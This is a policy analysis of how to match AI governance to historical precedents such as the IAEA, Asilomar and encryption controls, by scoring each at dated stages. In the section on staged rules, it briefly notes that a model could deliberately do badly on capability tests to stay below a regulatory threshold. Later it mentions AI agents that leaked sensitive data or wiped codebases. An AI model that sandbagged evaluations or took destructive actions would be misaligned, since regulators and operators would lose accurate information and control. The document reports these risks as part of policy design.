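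The boldest forecasters, by contrast, expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, described a rapid rise to superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, which means the scenario was about a third too fast, though it was still among the more accurate forecasts. At the time of the first estimate, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could fully automate coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

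Forecasters did much better on AI's effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion is much slower than invention. A labour ministry can therefore rely more on present conditions than an agency concerned with cyberattacks can, because a new model's abilities matter for cyberattacks as soon as someone can use it.

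The scoring is limited evidence about endpoints. It covers 18 months, whereas treaties take years. It relies heavily on benchmarks, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the easier a task is to measure, the less it usually resembles complex professional work. No forecast of superintelligence has been tested, since the main ones haven't come due. The results are a good reason to expect the models of 2028 to be more capable than a typical forecaster would have predicted in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about 2040.

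### Matching the binding date

This report proposes a third approach, which is to match the state AI will have reached by the binding date, when a proposed rule would begin to apply in practice. An analyst estimates how long the rule will take to adopt, forecasts AI over that period only, and then looks for the stage of the precedent that resembles the forecast. This needs less foresight than endpoint matching, and it avoids writing a rule for a version of AI that will be gone by the time the rule applies.

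The precedents in earlier sections give some idea of lead times. The last column of the table adds each delay to December 2026.

| Start | Result | Delay | Same delay from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a pause on recombinant DNA, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 1 year 11 months | November 2028 |
| Atoms for Peace speech, December 1953 | IAEA founded, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | July 2030 |
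| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | NPT in force, March 1970 | 23 years 9 months | September 2050 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 | No rules yet; experts have until 2028 to draft them | At least 15 years | End of 2041 or later |

The talks on autonomous weapons are the most discouraging example. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether they would be binding. A rule that suited the weapons of 2013 would be out of date now that Russia and Ukraine fly self-steering drones.

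These delays depend on where one starts the clock, just as AI's age does. The NPT did not grow directly out of the Baruch Plan, and counting from 1965, when serious negotiations began, the treaty took less than five years. A similar delay would put an AI treaty in about 2031. The IAEA's date may be too early, because the agency did not adopt its first safeguards system until 1961. It is probably best to choose a lead time according to who has to consent. A single funder took two years to write its guidelines, an agency with weak powers took four to seven years, and a treaty between rivals took five to 24.

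Governments can move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention requiring states to report such accidents quickly was in force by October. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites Chernobyl among several cases to argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. It also finds that responses to crises work best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency was 29 years old when the reactor exploded. AI has no such agency, so governments can't count on having a treaty within six months of a disaster.

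Suppose that a national agency could issue binding safety standards by November 2028. METR's time horizon for the best models is now about a work week and doubles every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would grow roughly 80-fold by November 2028, to more than a year and a half of work. If the doubling time returned to METR's original estimate of seven months, the horizon would reach about ten weeks. Under either forecast, the rule implies that the agency should write standards for systems that can carry out long projects with little supervision, and should not assume that a person will check every step.

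For an agency that opened in July 2030, the same two assumptions give about a year and a half and about 80 years of work. The second figure shows little except that the forecast has become useless. The longer the lead time, the less a rule's drafters know about what they are regulating, and the more reason they have to specify who will decide and how, and to leave the technical limits for later.

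The rule sometimes favours a stage close to AI's present state. Congress could pass a law within a year or so requiring chatbot companies to protect children, and the harms it wants to prevent are already happening, so matching the present is nearly right. A treaty limiting the training of new models would take longer, which favours a later stage. Plan A's agreement would come in 2029, three years after Plan A was published. That is faster than the IAEA was created, and the IAEA required much less of the superpowers. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology to monitor data centres would take one or two years to develop. Anyone who wants the agreement in 2029 should therefore be funding that technology by 2027, whatever they think of AI today.

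The binding date helps determine what a rule should contain, but it doesn't indicate whether governments will adopt the rule. That depends on the politics and evidence at the time of negotiation. A diplomat may be right that a treaty should cover the AI of 2031 and still fail to interest anyone in 2027. Matching a rule to the binding date also doesn't account for how AI will change afterward. The NPT has been in force for 56 years, and nobody can forecast AI that far ahead, so rules matched in this way need expiry dates or regular reviews.

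### What each mistake would cost

People can accept the same forecast and still disagree about what to do, because they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose that a strict rule causes a loss of 1 if AI turns out to be safe enough without it, and that having no strict rule causes a loss of 10 if AI turns out to be dangerous. Assume also that the rule prevents all the harm in the dangerous future. If the chance of that future is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the strict rule and 10p without it, so the strict rule is better when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

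So someone can think that AI will probably be fine and still reasonably want a strict rule. But this depends heavily on the ten-to-one ratio and on how well the rule works. If a missing rule is only as bad as a needless one, the break-even chance is 50 percent, and if it is 100 times worse, the chance is about 1 percent. At ten to one, a rule that prevented only half the harm would need a chance above one in six to be worthwhile.

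The sides dispute the ratio as well as the chance. The AI Futures Project thinks an uncontrolled race could end in human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, which would justify a ratio far above ten. Winter and Bullock are not convinced that the possible harms outweigh the possible benefits, because powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and delaying it could therefore also be catastrophic. They add that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, which shows that a needless rule can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that limiting who can have powerful AI may make catastrophes more likely. If they are right, such limits are a mistake at any value of p.

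Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the calculation itself. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and estimates of their probability differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking that principle.

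These are good reasons to distrust anyone who offers a precise figure. But a legislature that rejects the calculation still has to decide, and passing nothing in effect treats the danger as too small or too uncertain to justify a rule. Rough numbers at least help people find out what they disagree about. Todd's results might persuade a senator to raise the chance of danger from 5 percent to 10 percent. That would be enough to justify the strict rule at ten to one, but not at two to one, where the break-even point is a third. In that second case, further argument about how fast AI is improving would probably not change the senator's decision.

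### Rules that tighten in stages

Legislators can pass a light rule now, with stricter ones that take effect when AI reaches a set trigger, so they may not have to choose between a strict rule and none. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up information, expertise and legal authority before they restrict anything. They think the first steps would burden companies very little. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies each to send the government an email every few months. Plan A is also staged, since its ceiling on capabilities rises as the two countries gain confidence.

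The earlier figures show who should favor a staged rule. Suppose preparing the rule means a loss of 0.1, its trigger works four times out of five if AI becomes dangerous, and it is never triggered needlessly.

| Chance of a dangerous future | Cost of no strict rule | Cost of a strict rule now | Cost of a staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
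| 50 percent | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Staging helps most when someone is undecided. A person who puts the chance at 50 percent should prefer the strict rule unless the trigger works more than 92 percent of the time.

Leicht doubts that anyone can design such a trigger. If it depends on an expert panel's judgement, companies won't know when the rule will apply to them. If it depends on specific tests, developers can train their models to affect the results, or have a model deliberately do badly to stay below the limit. Governments could wait for visible effects on jobs or crime, which are harder to fake, but a sudden technical advance could make AI dangerous before those effects appeared. The amount of computing power a company owns is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't show what the company will use that power for.

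He also sees a political problem. Voters credit legislators for solving visible problems, and a law that takes effect only later gives legislators little to campaign on. Small measures can also weaken the case for action, because it sounds odd to call AI the riskiest technology ever and then ask for only a reporting requirement. This political problem seems less serious than the problem with triggers, because legislators often delay the start of a rule to win over its opponents, and a senator can campaign on the light rules that apply at once.

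A trigger also has to allow for lead time. Even if Congress has already passed the stricter rule, an agency may need six months to hire inspectors and issue instructions. In that time, at the current pace measured by METR, the length of task that AI can complete would more than triple. An agency that wanted the rule in force before AI could complete three-month tasks unaided would have to set the trigger at tasks of less than one month. It could use several triggers and act on whichever came first, so that a company would have to evade all of them. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions, because amending SB 1047's cost limit would have required a new bill. They accept that this gives unelected officials a good deal of power and want Congress and the White House to supervise them closely.

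A staged rule can also start strict and relax later. The biologists at Asilomar chose this approach, and NIH could later loosen its guidelines on its own authority. Inspections under the NPT instead became stricter over time, but each state had to agree to the stricter ones, and some still haven't. An AI treaty that leaves its later stages to future consent could have the same problem, so its drafters would do better to get governments to accept those stages when they sign.

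## Scoring one precedent at several dates

One way to test a choice of precedent and date is to score the same precedent at another date and see whether the recommendation changes. The feature matrix that Vermeer published in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation, is good for practising this because it is short and its columns describe different periods.

### RAND's table

Vermeer scores four technologies on four features that affect how governments can control them. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses.

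| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses risks to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New developers face high barriers | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Has physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI has no column because Vermeer thinks its features will depend on how it develops. The three earlier scenarios take its place. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets, an agency like the IAEA might help. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, while protecting privacy and paying for useful research that companies neglect. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, trusted bodies such as the National Academies could help researchers agree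 on norms, as they did in genetic engineering.

Only one score in the table has a date. According to a footnote, the "No" for genetic engineering describes biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar meeting, and both the technology and the threats have changed since. The internet's barriers are scored as "decreasing over time", which covers several decades. But the internet's "No" for risk describes its beginning, since Vermeer explains that there were no overt risks to safety or national security at its inception and that such concerns arose much later. Encryption gets a "Yes" for dual use, which would have been wrong before the 1970s because it had almost no civilian users then.

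The text accompanying the table also switches dates. The genetic engineering column describes 1975, but one similarity Vermeer finds with AI is a commercial environment with large research budgets and enormous expected benefits. That fits human embryo editing in the 2010s much better than the biology of 1975.

Vermeer's table is more transparent than most because of the footnote. But a reader who looks across a row to see which technology AI most resembles is still comparing AI with the internet in the 1970s, biotechnology in 1975 and nuclear technology at no particular date.

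### Counting the matches

Vermeer doesn't add up the scores, so the table below gives each precedent one point for every feature on which it matches AI. It does this for three versions of AI, all risky and dual use. The first also has high barriers and controllable assets, which fairly describes the most advanced models today. The second is cheap to develop but still needs chips that governments can track. The third is cheap to develop and has no physical assets for governments to control. The internet gets a range because its barriers could count as high or low.

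| Precedent | Yes on all four | Low barriers, controllable assets | Low barriers, no controllable assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Internet | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Encryption products | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Biotechnology at Asilomar | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Biotechnology once it counts as dual use | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Nuclear technology falls from 4 to 2 and encryption rises from 2 to 4 because AI's scores for barriers and assets change. Biotechnology gains a point in every column when its own score for dual use changes. In the middle column, biotechnology scored as of Asilomar ties with nuclear technology and encryption, but once it counts as dual use it is the only perfect match.

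The score that makes the difference is open to dispute even for 1975, where it is "No". South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers excluded biological warfare from the meeting because they feared alarmist overreactions. Their stated reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, but the convention came into force only on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). The secret Soviet weapons programme, FERMENT, was already using recombinant DNA, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. The "No" is therefore a fair account of what the scientists discussed but a poor one of what the technology could do.

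The date when recombinant DNA became dual use also depends on the definition. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject from recombinant DNA and embryo editing, because an international norm prohibits them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* distinguishes definitions based on a technology's inherent characteristics from those based on its users and their circumstances. Recombinant DNA met the first kind of definition as soon as it could make a germ more dangerous, but whether it met the second depends on who was using it and what outsiders knew. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1980 that the convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and a National Academy of Sciences report described the dual-use dilemma in biology in 2004. The change could be defended as happening in 1975, 1980 or 2004.

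The internet's "No" for risk is easier to update. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. If the internet of that year gets a "Yes" for risk and counts as having low barriers, its four scores match those of dual-use biotechnology. Governments have treated the two very differently, so four features are too few to determine what kind of rules a technology needs. Vermeer similarly notes that the description of the scenario resembling nuclear technology could also fit driverless cars.

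A precedent with a high score may still be a poor one to copy. Encryption is a perfect match for AI that is cheap to develop and has no controllable assets, but Vermeer warns against copying the export controls on encryption, which failed. For AI of that kind, Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering, although it scores lower. This makes sense if a close match means that similar policies would probably have similar results, because a close match to a failure is then a reason to try a different policy.

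### Why 1946 and 1968 get the same score

Nuclear technology scores "Yes" on all four rows in both 1946 and 1968, if the peaceful uses that people expected in 1946 count towards dual use. So even if AI matches nuclear technology on every row, a diplomat can't use the match to predict whether an AI agreement would fail like the Baruch Plan or be adopted like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All four rows describe the technology, and much of what changed between those dates was political.

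The table below adds a fifth row, prompted by Vermeer's report, for whether the main parties broadly agree on what to do about the risks. One of the report's main themes is that rules work when the people they affect agree on norms, and its summary lists consensus about risks among the ways the four technologies differ. AI gets a "No" for late 2026 because Trump spoke against global regulation of AI in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The other scores are Vermeer's, except that biotechnology counts as dual use in 2019.

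| Precedent and date | Main parties broadly agree | Matches with AI today, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology, 1946 | No | 5 |
| Nuclear technology, 1968 | Yes | 4 |
| Encryption, 1979 | Yes | 2 |
| Encryption, 1995 | No | 3 |
| Biotechnology, 1975 | Yes | 2 |
| Biotechnology, 2019 | No | 4 |

Biotechnology's score changes most with the date. In 1975 it is a weak match for AI, and people take from it the lesson that scientists can agree to hold back. By 2019 it matches AI as well as nuclear technology in 1968 does, but the lesson is much less encouraging. When prominent scientists called for a worldwide pause on gene-edited babies that year, other leading scientists called a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful.

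Each precedent matches AI better at the date when people disagreed. This follows automatically from giving AI a "No" in the row for agreement, and it doesn't mean that AI talks will fail. The disagreement of 1946 was followed by a treaty 22 years later, and negotiators hope to bring about agreement on AI too. But the current lack of agreement is a good reason not to borrow a rule from 1968 and assume that the agreement behind it will follow.

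People can also add a row to get the result they want. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* discusses people who compare Ukraine today with Czechoslovakia in 1938. Anyone who makes that comparison is treating the differences as unimportant, including Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. Someone who leaves a row out of a matrix makes the same kind of decision, usually without defending it. It is safer to choose the rows and write down why each matters before scoring anything.

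Some rows need more than a "Yes" or "No". Long-range rockets have been dual use since the start of the space age, but they became easier to control as they matured. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze but could not agree on inspections, partly because the Soviet space programme and armed forces shared rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s long-range missiles increasingly sat in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit them without on-site inspections.

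Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to classify as military or civilian. By the late 1970s the same vehicle could repair a satellite or sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. It is therefore more useful to ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones than whether it is dual use. For AI they mostly can't, since the same model can write software for a bank or an army.

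### How to do the scoring

1. Choose the rows and define them. If expected uses count as dual use for one technology, they have to count for all of them.
2. Put a date on every column, including AI's. A technology that changed a great deal needs more than one column.
3. Write the evidence next to each score, with its date.
4. Repeat the scoring for at least one other date in the precedent's history, and for AI both today and on the binding date of the proposed rule.
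5. Keep the conclusions that hold at every date. For the rest, state which date they depend on.

Writing down the evidence often settles an apparent disagreement. Vermeer thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in needing an extremely high level of technology and expertise. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats AI's "far lower barriers to entry" as a key difference from nuclear technology. These claims would give opposite scores in the same row, but they refer to different activities. Training a leading model is still very hard, but a model spreads easily once its developer has released the weights, which is the danger *Three Lenses* describes. A row called "barriers to entry" should specify which activity it covers.

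Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies* reviews a 2012 book edited by Jonathan Tucker, whose team scored 14 biological and chemical technologies as high, medium or low on a list of features. Some features concerned the risk of misuse, such as how easy misuse would be and how soon it might happen. Others concerned how governable the technology was, including its maturity, how fast it was advancing and how far it had spread. Only one technology, miniature devices for making chemicals, scored high on both risk and governability, so the book made it the top priority.

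The reviewer, Michael Moodie, asks whether another group with equal expertise would have given the same scores. If not, a government that relied on the method could have quite different priorities depending on who did the scoring. Giving maturity its own row improves on RAND's table because it makes the scorers think about what stage a technology has reached, but the scores still describe a single date.

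Moodie's worry is easier to deal with in a small table. When two people disagree about a score, they can try both scores and see whether the conclusion changes. In the first example above, nuclear technology is the closest match for AI today whether or not biotechnology counts as dual use, so they don't need to settle that question. If AI becomes cheap to develop while chips remain controllable, the answer determines which precedent is closest, so the question deserves some research.

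Suppose a government wants an international agency to inspect AI data centres, modelled on the IAEA, and expects it to open in July 2030. Nuclear technology gets the same scores on RAND's four features in 1957, when the IAEA opened, as in 1968, so the choice between those dates doesn't affect the proposal. AI matches all four scores today. In 2030 it will still match all four if dangerous models need scarce chips, but it will match only two if people can train such models cheaply on ordinary computers, which could undermine the proposal.

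One sentence is enough to report a result like this:

> AI in [date] matches [precedent] in [date] on [number] of [total] features ([features]), which supports [policy] unless [the change that would reverse the conclusion].

For the inspection agency, the sentence would read: "AI in December 2026 matches nuclear technology in 1957 on all four of RAND's features, which supports an inspection agency unless dangerous models no longer need scarce chips by 2030." Someone who opposes the agency then knows which claim to attack. The sentence is also short enough for a briefing paper, which matters if governments want to use comparisons like this routinely. An article in War on the Rocks argues for building similar methods from applied history into official decision-making.

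The sentence leaves out politics because RAND's four rows also omit it. Adding politics as a fifth row makes AI a closer match for nuclear technology in 1946 than in 1968. An accurate version of the sentence would add that the main powers do not yet agree on what the agency should do.

### Four mistakes and their signs

The easiest mistake is to mix dates in one table. The usual signs are a column heading that names a technology but no year, and scores that include words such as "initially" or "over time". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) grades several cooperation problems on five conditions, using a four-level scale. It rates AI governance as extreme on three conditions and nuclear rivalry between states as extreme on two. It acknowledges that such grades change, and describes how climate change moved from high to extreme on one condition, but it does not date the nuclear grades.

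The date matters most for enforcement, which the paper rates as infeasible with existing means for AI but only very difficult for nuclear non-proliferation. The nuclear grade is reasonable for any year since the IAEA got its inspectors, but not for 1946, when there were none. Part of the difference between the two grades may therefore exist because nuclear technology has had inspectors for decades and AI has none.

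Another mistake is to pick a date because its outcome is known. A sign of this is that the stated reason for choosing a precedent includes how it turned out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) focuses on nuclear arms control partly because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers successfully building verification and trust. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to learn how verification works, but a precedent chosen for its success provides no evidence that today's powers will reach an agreement. The paper also sets other precedents aside on the grounds that using several would fragment its argument. Adding one failure from the same history, such as the missile talks of 1964 or the talks on anti-satellite weapons, would take only a paragraph and give readers a better idea of the odds of success.

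People also treat one date as if it were a technology's whole history. They tend to name the precedent after a place or a project, as in "an Asilomar for AI" or "a Manhattan Project for AI". Luis Campos, a historian of science who helped organise Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that the ideas agreed there were meant for academic research, and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later. In the mid-1980s, Washington was deciding which agencies would regulate which parts of biotechnology. Because AI companies sell products, that period is probably a better comparison than Asilomar in 1975 for many questions about them.

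The last mistake is to keep using a comparison after AI has changed. This is easy to spot if each score lists the date of its evidence, because the newest evidence about AI will be older than the models the rule is meant to cover. In 2024 Vermeer wrote that US public bodies were not yet leading AI governance, that AI catastrophe scenarios were less detailed than nuclear ones, and that developers had promptly ignored the 2023 call for a pause. All three claims were fair at the time, but California has since passed a law on the largest developers, and Anthropic has voluntarily delayed a training run.

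The evidence of harm has grown too. A more recent paper from RAND lists AI agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped companies' codebases, and chatbots that gave people harmful advice. None of these harms is close to a catastrophe, and AI would also have scored "Yes" for risk in 2024. But the score is now based on actual incidents as well as predictions, which should make it harder to dispute.

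### When to score again

Vermeer mentions two developments that would justify scoring AI again. One is that dangerous models become easy to create on general-purpose computers. That would change AI's scores for barriers and assets, and encryption would replace nuclear technology as the closest match. The other is an incident that makes the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk, which might give a pause a better chance. In the five-row table, such an incident could eventually change AI's "No" on agreement to a "Yes", though nuclear technology still had a "No" in 1946, the year after Hiroshima.

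A few other events would also change a score. If someone stole or published the weights of a leading model, the barriers to using it would suddenly fall, though training another would be as hard as before. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a specific limit, only the political row would change. A new benchmark record usually changes none of the scores. The exception is a result showing that a model can do a new kind of damage, such as helping an amateur make a weapon.

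Some of the most important changes happen too gradually to count as events. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls a little at a time, so AI doesn't stop having high barriers on any particular day. Whoever draws up the table can deal with this by setting a threshold in advance. For example, barriers might count as low once a university laboratory can afford to train a model as capable as the best of 2026. Without a threshold, people who like the current precedent can always say that barriers are still high enough for it to apply.
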